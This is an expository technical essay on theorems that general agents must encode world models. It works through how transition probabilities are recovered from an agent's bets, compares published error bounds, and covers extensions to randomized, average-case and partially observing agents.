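
An optimal robot turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2 and left when k is 3 or more. The observer raises k from 0, sees the robot switch at 3, and estimates P as 3/10.

A robot that isn't optimal may switch in the wrong place, but each wrong bet raises its failure rate. If it bets on "at most 2", it wins at most 38.3 per cent of the time when it could have won 61.7 per cent, so its failure rate is at least 0.38. A wrong bet at k = 3 makes the failure rate at least 0.46, and a wrong bet at k = 1 or k = 4 makes it at least 0.82. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must therefore make the same bets as an optimal one. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may bet either way at k = 2 and k = 3, so it could switch at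 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

Richens and colleagues show that the chances are binomial in any environment that meets the assumptions. They first add an imaginary action that returns the agent to state s from any other state. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable success probability, and this one makes the best policy easy to find. They then show that an agent without the imaginary action can do equally well, because it can eventually reach s with certainty and the goal sets no deadline.

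### From the switching point to the error bound

Let N be the number of tries and X the number of successes. X has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). If the agent bets on "at most k", it can win with probability at most Pr(X ≤ k), and the premise requires this to be at least 1 − δ times Pr(X > k). The two probabilities add up to 1, so

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The same minimum applies to Pr(X > k) if the agent bets on "more than k". With δ = 0.1, the agent never takes a bet with less than a 47.4 per cent chance of winning.

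Let k\* be the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k" successes. At k\* − 1 it bets on more than k\* − 1 successes, which means at least k\*. Both Pr(X ≤ k\*) and Pr(X ≥ k\*) must therefore be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For an optimal agent this bound is one half, so k\* is a median of X and lies within 1 of the mean NP.

For other agents, the proof uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any random quantity, the probability of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Since this probability must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), t² can be at most 1/(1 − δ), and so

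|k\* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate P̂ = k\*/N. A goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1, because the initial bet is one sub-goal and each try adds two. The first is to reach the state and take the action, and the second is to get the required outcome. A depth of 100 therefore allows only 49 tries. Replacing N by (n − 1)/2 in the error gives the bound in the theorem.

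The observer repeats the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. With 49 tries, each combination could need up to 49 informative questions, for a total of about 98,000. Halving the range of possible values of k with each question reduces the total to about 12,000.

Although the theorem's premise covers every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only these bets, so an agent that was good at the bets and bad at everything else would still have to encode the transition probabilities. The bets are unusual tasks, though. With 49 tries, the two options together list about 560 trillion possible orders of success and failure. The depth limit allows this because it restricts the length of a sequence, not the number of alternatives. Cifuentes has since found a proof that uses only choices between two sequences.

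### Why the bound is sharper for small failure rates

The Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, including very lopsided ones whose median is a standard deviation from the mean. With many tries, the binomial distribution's median is much closer to its mean, because the distribution approaches the symmetrical bell curve, whose median and mean coincide.

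With P = 0.5 and 49 tries, the mean is 24.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5. For δ = 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality allows the agent to switch anywhere from 21 to 28. The actual binomial probabilities allow only 24 or 25, since a wrong bet at k = 23 or k = 25 would mean a failure rate of at least 0.37. The estimate k\*/N is then off by about 0.01, while the general bound allows an error of 0.075.

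For small δ and large N, Richens and colleagues therefore approximate the binomial distribution by the bell curve. They also use (k\* − ½)/N as the estimate. The error is then at most about

δ·√( πP(1 − P)/(8N) ) + 3/N,

which is of order δ/√n + 1/n.

The 1/n term arises because k\* must be a whole number. Even an optimal agent's choices locate the mean only to within about one success, which changes the estimate by about 1/N over N tries. The δ/√n term comes from the agent's mistakes. The minimum chance of winning, (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), is about ½ − δ/4 when δ is small. Near the middle of a bell curve, lowering the probability by δ/4 moves the switching point by about 0.63·δ standard deviations. The standard deviation grows as √N, so dividing by N gives an error proportional to δ/√N.

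With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the sharper formula gives 0.066 at a depth of 100, hardly better than the general bound of 0.075. At a depth of 10,000 it gives about 0.001, compared with 0.0075 for the general bound. Even for an optimal agent, the general bound shrinks only as 1/√n. But it holds for every δ below 1 and every depth above 1, while the sharper formula is an approximation that fails when P is very close to 0 or 1. Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) and Cifuentes have since obtained faster rates by other methods.

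### Why a high failure rate can still require an accurate model

According to the general bound, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at a depth of 1,000 must encode P = 0.5 as accurately as an optimal agent must at a depth of 100, even though the first agent could fail nine times out of ten at tasks that the best policy always achieves.

This is because a small error about P can lead to very bad bets over a long series of tries. In 500 tosses of a fair coin, more than 300 heads come up only a few times in a million. An agent that believed the coin landed heads 65 per cent of the time would bet on more than 300 heads. It would almost always lose, while the other bet would almost certainly win, so its failure rate for that goal would exceed 0.999. Even an agent with a failure rate as high as 0.9 therefore cannot be making a mistake this large. With more tries, the range of likely outcomes narrows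 as a share of the total, so smaller mistakes lead to equally high failure rates. For any fixed δ below 1, the error bound goes to zero as n grows.

But Lu and colleagues prove that no suboptimal agent can keep δ fixed across every depth n if its choices depend only on the goal and the current state.

Rare transitions need far more depth than common ones for the same relative accuracy. For a transition with P = 0.001, a depth of 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of P takes a depth of about 222,000, compared with 223 when P = 0.5. The observer's procedure also rounds small probabilities down to zero. With 49 tries, an optimal agent bets that there will be no successes whenever P is below about 1.4 per cent, so it makes the same choices for a transition that happens once in a hundred tries as for one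 that never happens.

When a transition is certain or impossible, the error bound is zero. If a door never opens, a bet that it will open at least once can't succeed, so an agent with any failure rate below 1 must always bet against it. If the door always opens, the agent must bet on more than k openings until k reaches N. In both cases the estimate k\*/N is exactly right, however poor the agent is otherwise. If every action in an environment has a fixed outcome, the estimates therefore form a perfect model.

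### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is undefined at a goal depth of 1, where the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues show in their second theorem that an agent doesn't need a world model to be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next move, so this gap isn't a weakness of the proof.

This agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead into each set of target states to be optimal. Suppose all actions have the same effects, as when a player can roll a die with either hand. Every choice is then optimal, whether a six comes up one time in six or nine times in ten. Any policy the observer sees is therefore compatible with every value of P between 0 and 1.

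The deeper goals avoid this problem because the robot bets by turning left or right before it pushes the door. The turn shows what the robot expects without changing the chance that the door opens. If a goal consists only of the next outcome, the robot can't make a separate bet.

A one-step agent's choices still carry information about its environment. If it uses its left hand to aim for a six, a six must be at least as likely with the left hand as with the right. An observer who collects many comparisons like this can rule out some environments. But the comparisons don't give the size of any one probability, which a model needs to predict what will happen over many steps.

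### Recovering a model from agents that break the assumptions

The main theorem's premise is a worst-case condition, so if the agent fails completely at even one goal, δ equals 1 and the bound becomes infinite. To test whether a world model can still be recovered in such cases, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount.

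They used a simpler recovery procedure, with weaker guarantees. The agent first chooses between one success and one failure, which shows whether it treats P as above or below one half. If above, it then chooses between a long run of successes and a shorter run of failures. With P = 0.8, for example, 50 successes in a row are less likely than six failures in a row but more likely than seven. An optimal agent switches at seven, and the observer solves

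P⁵⁰ = (1 − P)^6.5

to get an estimate of 0.807. The exponent is 6.5 because the true balance lies somewhere between six and seven.

On these questions, some errors greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent has tried an action twice and seen the same result both times. If it concludes that the result is certain, it will bet on getting that result 50 times in a row rather than on getting a different result once. If the true probability is one half, its chance of success is about one in 10¹⁵, whereas the other choice would have given it a chance of one half. Every agent in the experiment had a failure rate of 1 for some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

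The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in a transition probability was 0.066 at a goal depth of 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 200. For those with the least experience, the error fell only from 0.171 at a depth of 10 to 0.155 at 200. Increasing the depth from 200 to 600 barely changed the error for either group.

The levelling off suggests that most of the remaining error came from the agents' own beliefs. With 10,000 steps and 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times on average. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.04. Deeper questions can't recover knowledge the agent never had. Twenty times as much experience reduced the error at large depths by a factor of five, close to the factor of 4.5 expected from sampling error alone.

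Richens and colleagues also plotted the recovered model's average error against the greatest depth n at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, like the theorem's bound. But the agents on this curve had different amounts of experience, and more experience improves both an agent's model and the depth it can handle. The curve therefore shows that more capable agents had better models, but it doesn't directly test how the bound changes with depth for a single agent. In a second plot, agents with lower average failure rates at a depth of 50 also had smaller model errors.

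The experiment is better evidence that the recovery procedure works than that agents need world models. All of the agents were model-based, meaning they explicitly estimated the transition probabilities and used those estimates to choose actions. Recovering the estimates from the agents' choices alone was a real test of the procedure, but the agents were already known to have a model. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) later recovered accurate models from agents that had learned only to estimate the value of their actions.

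### What it means to encode a model

The observer's procedure uses only the agent's choices and the list of states and actions. It never samples the environment, so the information about the transition probabilities must come from the agent. In this sense, the agent encodes a world model. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that the theorem covers. Interpretability methods, by contrast, usually have to fit a new probe for each network, which can make it unclear whether the information was in the network or in the probe.

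Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that any training method that produces such an agent also gives it accurate information about its environment. The method could still be one that never builds an explicit model, since the information may end up in the policy anyway. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn an environment's transition probabilities to within its error bound, no agent can learn to achieve the corresponding δ and n there.

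Their lay summary, *General agents need world models*, describes the result as "no capability without understanding", which goes further than the paper. The paper doesn't claim that the agent uses the model, and it makes no deeper claims about what the agent knows. An accurate model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any other goal in the same environment, but an agent that encodes the model may have no way to do so.

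The recovered model can also differ from what the agent believes. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its high failure rate would then make the theorem's guarantee weak or empty, though a probe of its activations might still find the model. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent's choices are instead nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is accurate, the same proof recovers the agent's model with the same error bound. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that one is necessary.

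## How loose are these bounds, and can they be tightened?

Richens and colleagues proved a bound several times larger than the error their argument allows, especially at low failure rates. A sharper inequality would remove part of the excess. Asking the agent different questions can reduce the error much further, but some of those questions concern goals that even the best policy almost never achieves.

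### A worked comparison

Suppose that a transition has probability P = 0.5 and the observer offers bets on N = 100 tries, which takes a goal depth of 201. An agent with failure rate δ never takes a bet whose chance of winning is below (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If we replace Chebyshev's inequality in the published proof with the bell curve, the error of the estimate is at most about

z·√(P(1 − P)/N),

where z is how many standard deviations below the mean one must go for the share of a bell curve below that point to fall to (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The published bound has 1/√(1 − δ) in place of z. The table compares the two in a worked calculation, and adds the switching points that the exact binomial probabilities allow.

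| δ | Lowest acceptable chance of winning | Published bound | Bell-curve shift | Possible switching points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 0.053 | 0.003 | 50 only |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.071 | 0.02 | 48 to 52 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.158 | 0.07 | 43 to 57 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.500 | 0.12 | 38 to 62 |

The switching point has to be a whole number, which can add about 0.01 to the bell-curve figures. It adds nothing here because the mean is exactly 50.

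Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound at both ends of the table. For an optimal agent, z is 0 but 1/√(1 − δ) is 1, so the published bound allows an error of one standard deviation. As δ approaches 1, 1/√(1 − δ) grows much faster than z. At δ = 0.99 the published bound is 0.5, so always guessing one half would satisfy it.

High failure rates are easy to fix. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent tries, would give

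√( ln((2 − δ)/(1 − δ)) / (2N) )

in the same proof. That is 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.15 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.1 it gives 0.061, slightly worse than Chebyshev, so low failure rates need the bell curve or the exact binomial probabilities. Cifuentes uses an inequality similar to Hoeffding's for agents that randomize. With 100 tries and δ = 0.1, that bound is 0.079.

### Rare transitions

The published bound can exceed the probability of a rare transition, because the relative error it allows is about

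1/√(NP(1 − δ)),

which for a given δ depends only on NP, the expected number of successes. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, NP is 1 and the bound is 0.0105, so the theorem doesn't even exclude an estimate of zero.

Chebyshev's inequality accounts for only part of the looseness. Using the exact probabilities instead, an agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at k = 1 if P = 0.01, which gives the right estimate, but it could also switch there if P were anywhere between about 0.006 and 0.018. Across that range, the chance of success for a robot that has to avoid the transition 100 times in a row falls from 55 per cent to 16 per cent.

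### Two sequences instead of 10³⁰

Together, the options in a single bet on 100 tries list 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes replaces each list with one sequence. In the sticking-door example, the robot succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens r times in a row, or if it turns right and the door then stays shut s times in a row. The best achievable chances are Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ, and an optimal robot chooses the larger. Richens and colleagues used this kind of question in their experiment, and Cifuentes works out how accurate it can be.

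The observer first asks the robot to choose between one opening and one failure, which shows whether P is above or below one half. Suppose P is below one half (if it is above, the observer swaps the roles of success and failure). The next choice is between one opening and N failures in a row. If the robot prefers the N failures, then P ≤ (1 − P)ᴺ. This is possible only if P is at most about (log N)/N, so the observer estimates P as zero. With N = 100, the observer makes this estimate for every P below about 0.033.

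Otherwise, the observer keeps s = N and varies r. Taking logarithms shows that Pʳ is at least (1 − P)ᴺ exactly when r/N is at most

α = log(1 − P)/log P.

The value of r at which the robot changes its choice therefore locates α to within 1/N. Since α rises steadily with P, the observer can convert it back into an estimate of P. The conversion magnifies the error most when P is small, because α then changes slowly. Cifuentes shows that it magnifies the error by at most 2·log(N + 1), so for an optimal agent the estimate is off by at most

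2·log(N + 1)/N.

The new bound shrinks faster than 1/√N but starts higher. At N = 100 it is 0.092, while the older bound is 0.05 for an optimal agent and P = 0.5. The new bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 700 tries. It is also loose, because it applies the worst-case magnification to every P. Near P = 0.5, α changes almost six times as fast as P, so locating α to within 0.01 locates P to within about 0.002.

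Failures add little to the error. If δ is below one half, the error in α is at most (1 + |log(1 − δ)|)/N, or about 1.1/N for δ = 0.1, but the run of openings may now have to be up to three times as long. Cifuentes assumes δ is below one half only to simplify the proof, and expects the method to work for any δ below 1.

The new premise is weaker in one respect, because the agent has to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, and the proof uses a number of them proportional to N. But these goals can be extremely hard to achieve. If P = 0.5, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about one in 10³⁰. An agent with δ = 0.1 must still choose 99 openings in a row over 100 failures in a row, because the openings are twice as likely. Nobody could check this choice by counting successes, and an agent that learned only from its successes would never get feedback on it. In the original bets,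 by contrast, the better option always wins at least half the time.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. They argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, so a single failure rate across all goals reflects only the worst part. Their method examines one transition at a time, using only goals whose best achievable success probability depends on that transition alone.

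Each question offers exactly r successes in N tries against exactly r + 1. The two options are equally likely when P = (r + 1)/(N + 1), so an optimal agent's choices place P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(N + 1). The estimate is the midpoint. For a certified transition and any δ below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, N = 100 and δ = 0.01, the newer bound is 0.008 and the older bound is 0.050. At δ = 0.1 the gap is much smaller, with bounds of 0.037 and 0.053. The newer bound's second term doesn't depend on N, so at δ = 0.1 more tries can't reduce that bound below 0.031, and the older bound is smaller beyond about 240 tries.

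In Lu and colleagues' experiment, ten agents each learned from 4,000 random steps in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. For δ = 0.01 and N = 100, the new bound averaged 0.67 per cent. They compare this with 5.31 per cent for the older bound, but their detailed results show that 5.31 is how far the older bound exceeded the measured error. The new bound exceeded it by 0.35. They also put 100 into both formulas, although it stands for the number of tries in one and goal depth in the other. With 100 tries in both, the older bound would be about 4 per cent, so the new one is about six times tighter. In their results for δ = 0.15 and 300 or more tries, the older bound was tighter.

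At δ = 0.01 and N = 100, the procedure certified 7.3 per cent of the transitions tested, and at δ = 0.15 it certified 40 per cent. Another table, for a world based on Atari games, is hard to reconcile with the theorem. It lists a mean error of 0.053 for δ = 0.01 and N = 100, but the theorem's bound for those values is below 0.008 for every P. The two are consistent only if the average included transitions that had failed certification.

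The main limitation is that certifying a transition requires the true value of P, or a very good estimate of it. The procedure works out which values of P would make the agent's choices acceptable at the given δ, and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. An observer who knows P could find the error by subtracting it from the estimate being checked, so the error bound adds no information about that transition. Certified transitions also have low errors partly because the procedure keeps only those where the agent's choices are acceptable under the true value.

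The method is more useful as an audit in a simulator, where the true probabilities are available. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it walked into walls and got stuck in loops.

### The lower bound and what it shows

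Lu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, from which they conclude that the 1/N term in their formula is the best possible. The bound concerns an observer who assumes that an agent is competent and looks for a world model in which its behaviour makes sense. If a robot achieves a goal 40 per cent of the time when the best policy would achieve it 80 per cent of the time, its true failure rate, measured against the best policy, is 0.5. In a false model where the robot's route is easier than it really is, or the alternatives are harder, that rate might be only 0.1, so the robot would look competent.

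Such a model has to be wrong by a minimum amount. If its next-state probabilities are off by at most Δ for every state and action, the success probability of any policy over n steps changes by at most nΔ. To make an agent with a failure rate above γ appear to have one of at most δ, some transition must therefore be wrong by more than about

(γ − δ)V\*/((2 − δ)n),

where V\* is the best achievable success probability. For the robot and a task of 100 steps, that is about 0.0017. Lu and colleagues say that such a false model can always be constructed, but their proof assumes that one exists. Sometimes none does. An agent that has to press a button immediately and doesn't press it fails in every possible world.

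The lower bound is a good reason to check that an agent is competent before inferring a world model from its behaviour. It doesn't show that the upper bound is tight, because it covers only agents that violate the upper bound's premise. To prove tightness, one needs a single policy that satisfies the premise in two environments whose values of P differ by as much as the upper bound allows. Nobody could then tell from the policy which environment was the true one.

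For the particular questions that Lu and colleagues ask, this is easy. An optimal agent gives the same answers for every P between k/(N + 1) and (k + 1)/(N + 1), so no estimate can have a smaller worst-case error than 1/(2(N + 1)). But other questions of the same depth give much more information. In a second worked calculation, let the observer offer a choice between A listed sequences with four successes in ten tries and B listed sequences with five. An optimal agent chooses the five-success list exactly when

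P > A/(A + B).

There are 210 sequences with four successes and 252 with five, so the observer can test P against 210/421, 210/419 and thousands of other fractions. With ten tries, the observer can then locate a probability near one half to within about 0.001, compared with 0.045 using the questions of Lu and colleagues. The 1/N term therefore comes from the questions they chose and does not limit what an observer can learn from an agent's choices.

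The same approach explains why their other term doesn't shrink. When the options differ by one success, a failure rate of δ leaves the odds P/(1 − P) uncertain by a factor of 1/(1 − δ), regardless of the number of tries. If the options have 25 and 75 successes in 100 tries, the same factor applies to the fiftieth power of the odds, so the odds themselves are far less uncertain. Near P = 0.5 with δ = 0.1, the remaining error is about 0.0005, a hundredth of the published bound. The premise of Richens and colleagues also covers these goals, so their theorem could give this accuracy without any new assumption.

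The bound couldn't be much tighter for goals that depend on up to 100 tries of a single transition. An agent that chooses as if the transition's probability P were 0.5 has a failure rate below 0.1 on all such goals, whether the true value is 0.49975 or 0.50025. Its choices are the same in both cases, so any estimate of P based on them must be off by at least 0.00025 in one of them.

The extra accuracy comes from goals that are nearly impossible. When P is near 0.5, exactly 25 successes in 100 tries occur less than once in five million attempts. Suppose instead that the premise covers only goals about these 100 tries that the best policy achieves at least half the time. An error of 0.003 in P changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most about 0.024, so a wrong choice caused by that error lowers the chance of success by at most 0.048, which is less than a tenth of one half. An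 agent can therefore be wrong by 0.003 and still keep its failure rate below 0.1. This is almost the same as the bell-curve shift in the table. So for goals that an agent has a fair chance of achieving, the original bets are already close to the best possible questions, and the excess in the published bound comes mainly from Chebyshev's inequality.

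## What is forced if the agent is good only on average, or sees only part of the world?

Richens and colleagues' theorem requires a single failure rate that holds for every goal, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that is hopeless at even one goal. But test scores are usually averages, and many trained agents choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi proved necessity theorems for agents like these, starting from a short calculation about two bets.

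### What a loss reveals about a bet

Suppose exactly one of two bets will win. The better one wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so m measures how far the odds are from even. An agent that takes the worse bet with probability w wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Its normalized regret is therefore δ = w·4m/(1 + 2m), which gives

w = δ(1 + 2m)/(4m).

If the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time, m is 0.25. An agent with a regret of 0.05 then takes the worse bet with probability 0.075 and wins 71.25 per cent of the time instead of 75.

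The same regret restricts the agent much less when the odds are nearly even. If the better bet wins 51 per cent of the time, an agent that always takes the worse one has a regret of only 0.04. If an agent also has to carry out its bet, for example by pushing a door a hundred times, part of its regret may come from carrying it out badly, so the formula gives only an upper limit on w.

Cifuentes uses the same relation to extend the worst-case theorem to agents that choose at random. Setting w to one half in the formula gives m = δ/(2(1 − δ)). When the margin exceeds this value, the agent must favour the better bet, and an observer who knows the agent's probabilities can see which bet that is. The margin must exceed 0.056 for δ = 0.1 and 0.33 for δ = 0.4. For δ = 0.5 it would have to exceed 0.5, which is impossible, so the proof works only for δ below one half.

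With N tries of a transition whose probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5 and 100 tries, this bound rises from 0.08 at δ = 0.1 to 0.18 at δ = 0.49. The original bound for deterministic agents is 0.07 at δ = 0.49. Cifuentes finds the difference natural and compares it to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast randomized test needs less number theory than the deterministic one.

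### Averaging over all the bets

Nayebi keeps the bets on "at most k" or "more than k" successes in N tries, but requires only that the agent's regret be at most δ̄ when averaged over every k and every combination of state, action and next state. To estimate P, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all k, subtracts one half from the sum and divides the result by N.

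A sum is much less sensitive to occasional mistakes than the switching point that Richens and colleagues use. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and a robot betting on 100 pushes bets correctly for every k except k = 0. The smallest k at which it bets on "at most k" is then 0, so their procedure would estimate that the door never opens. The sum falls only from 30 to 29, which gives an estimate of 0.285.

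The theorem is that

average |P̂ − P| ≤ 2t · average √(P(1 − P)/N) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where the averages run over all transitions. The constants depend on a cut-off margin m₀ between 0 and ½, which the observer can choose: c = 4m₀/(1 + 2m₀) and t = √((1 + 2m₀)/(1 − 2m₀)).

The proof splits the bets by whether their margin is below m₀. Regret hardly restricts the agent on bets below m₀, so the proof allows for the agent getting all of them wrong. Chebyshev's inequality shows that these bets lie within t standard deviations of the expected number of successes, which gives the term with √N. On bets with larger margins, the probability of a wrong choice is at most the regret divided by c, which gives δ̄/c. The 1/N term comes from rounding to whole numbers of successes.

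With m₀ = 0.25, an average regret of 0.05 and P = 0.5 for every transition, the two main terms are 0.173 and 0.075 for 100 tries, and 0.017 and 0.075 for 10,000 tries. In the worst-case theorem the error goes to zero as goals get deeper, but here the δ̄/c term remains.

No proof could remove that remainder entirely. An agent that acts as if P were 0.55 when it is 0.5 chooses wrongly only for values of k between about 50 and 55 per cent of N. Even if it loses everything on those bets, its average regret is only about 0.05. The same agent would be optimal if P were 0.55, so any estimate based on its choices must be off by at least 0.025 in one of the two cases, however large N is.

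Averaging over transitions causes a bigger problem. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" has an average regret below 0.05, because it does badly only on transitions that are likely. The model recovered from this agent sets every probability to zero, so its average error is 0.05. In an environment with 1,000 states, the same strategy has an average regret below 0.001. The theorem is correct in these cases, but an average regret shows that the agent knows anything only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. The same regret would be more informative if the evaluation gave more weight to transitions that actually happen.

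### Goals about states the agent can't see

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the true state of its environment. Cifuentes found that if the goals stay the same, the bound for random agents holds even for an agent that sees nothing.

Imagine a robot without sensors in a building with a sticking door. If it moves at random for long enough, it will keep returning to the door and pushing it, and each push opens the door with probability P even though the robot can't tell. The number of openings in N pushes therefore follows the same binomial distribution as before. The robot's first move, left or right, is still a bet on that number, so a robot that bets well must have information about P.

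Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive". The goals refer to real states that the agent may never see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals mentioned only observations, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without any information about P. The proof also depends on unlimited time. Random wandering is as good as any other policy only because delay carries no penalty, and Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

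It's also hard to see how such an agent would arise, because the robot can't learn P from its own experience. Somebody would have to tell it P, or report after each attempt whether it had succeeded. I read the theorem more as a fact about these particular goals than as evidence about what agents learn when they see only part of the world.

### Forecasting what comes next

Nayebi instead defines goals by what the agent will observe. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, such as "walk to the end of the corridor and turn left" and "see a lift". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, then takes the actions, and succeeds if its bet was right. Let p be the probability of the event given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for all tests. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced it in 2001 as an alternative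 to describing hidden states directly.

The formula for two bets applies with m = |p − ½|. If the average regret is 0.05 and half of the evaluation consists of bets with margins of at least 0.25, the agent takes the worse side of those bets at most 15 per cent of the time. This result nearly restates its premise, since each goal is already a forecast. Applying it to ordinary work would require showing that doing the work well involves such forecasts. Nayebi accepts that a theorem of this kind can't prove that an agent must make distinctions that are never tested by its goals.

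We learn nothing from an evaluation in which every bet is nearly even, since any answer will do, or in which "yes" is almost always right, since an agent can always say "yes". Nayebi therefore requires p to be at least ½ + m₀ in at least a share η of the evaluation, and at most ½ − m₀ in at least the same share. An agent that always gives the same answer then has an average regret of at least η·c. With η = 0.1 and m₀ = 0.25, this bound is 0.067, so only an average regret below 0.067 rules out such an agent.

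These conditions still allow trivial evaluations. Half of the tests could be about events that always happen and the other half about events that never do. An agent could then score perfectly by reading the question, without remembering anything about its surroundings.

### Bets against a lottery

Even an optimal agent's answers to these bets may not reveal p. Nayebi proves this with an example that amounts to a lamp in a sealed box. The lamp is permanently red with probability r and permanently green otherwise, and no action affects it. Whenever r is above one half, the best bet is red, so an optimal agent gives the same answers whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. In a fully observed environment, the observer could ask about many tries of the same transition, but here every look at the lamp shows the same colour.

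Comparing the event with a lottery does reveal p. The agent can bet on the event or take a ticket that wins with a known probability λ, and an optimal agent bets on the event whenever p is above λ. Suppose there are K = 10 tickets, with winning chances of 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 per cent. If the lamp is red with probability 0.72, an optimal agent bets on red over the seven worst tickets but not over the three best, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. If the agent randomizes, the estimate is its probability of betting on the event, averaged over the tickets.

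Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ now includes all K tickets in its average. An optimal agent's estimate can be off by half the gap between neighbouring tickets, or 1/(2K), and squaring this gives the second term. With a single ticket at λ = ½, the bound is ¼, which is no better than always guessing one half.

The regret term comes from the same arithmetic as the scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. The rain tickets in the approximate version of Wentworth's theorem also used it: acting on q instead of p lost (p − q)²/2 on average. With an average regret of δ̄, the typical error can therefore be as large as √(2δ̄), which is 0.14 when δ̄ is 0.01.

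This bound is fairly tight. If there are many tickets, an agent that acts as if a probability of 0.5 were 0.6 has an average regret of just under 0.009, a loss of less than 1 per cent. At that regret, the theorem allows an error of 0.13, and the agent's actual error is 0.1.

Threshold bets give the probabilities for one history at a time. A full model also needs rules for updating them after each action and observation. Nayebi shows how to recover these rules if the updates are linear and the observer can place the agent in enough different situations, but the guarantee holds only when average regret is very low. With five tests, five actions and ten possible observations, I calculate from the theorem's condition that it must be below about 0.0001. This assumes a favourable case with five histories, each of which makes a different test certain to succeed and the other four certain to fail.

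### Starting again from the same point

Restarting the environment is another way round the sealed-box problem, because each restart draws the lamp's colour afresh. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (2026), Goyal and Yadav use restarts to recreate the agent's history and then probe the agent repeatedly from there. They show that in a POMDP, an environment whose state the agent sees only in part, any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

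Recreating a history exactly can take many restarts. If a history contains 20 observations that each had a probability of one half, it recurs about once in a million restarts. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same probabilities for the hidden states. This adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Their result allows for imperfect restarts, but unlike the other theorems here, it applies only to optimal agents.

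### What the agent has to remember

Suppose a hotel robot reads a room number in the lobby and then enters a lift that looks the same on every trip. Turning left on the third floor leads to the correct door with probability 0.75 if the number was 301, and 0.25 if it was 309. A robot whose memory is identical in the two cases has to bet the same way in both on whether turning left will work, so its probabilities of making the worse bet in each case add up to 1. Its regret, averaged over the two cases, is therefore at least one third. Tossing a coin achieves exactly this minimum, because it wins half the time when 75 per cent was possible.

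Nayebi's memory theorem extends this to a whole evaluation, which randomly draws a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. Let a be the probability that the test calls for opposite bets on the two histories, each with a margin of at least m₀, but the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them. Then the average regret is at least a·c/2, where c is the minimum regret from a wrong bet at that margin. For m₀ = 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can confuse such histories in at most 3 per cent of draws. The limit on a is proportional to the regret instead of its square root because the theorem counts only bets with a margin of at least m₀, so each mistake adds at least c. An agent that looks only at the test can't bet correctly on both histories, because the same test calls for a different bet on each.

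*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an observer must know the agent's goal to recover a model from its behaviour, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model. Even then, recovering a model doesn't show whether the agent represents it. The memory theorem does constrain the agent's internal state, but only weakly, because it rules out only identical memories. A neural network's activations are almost never exactly identical after two different histories, so even a bad network satisfies the theorem. The proof supports the more useful conclusion that the difference in memory must be large enough, or in the right place, to change the agent's bets.

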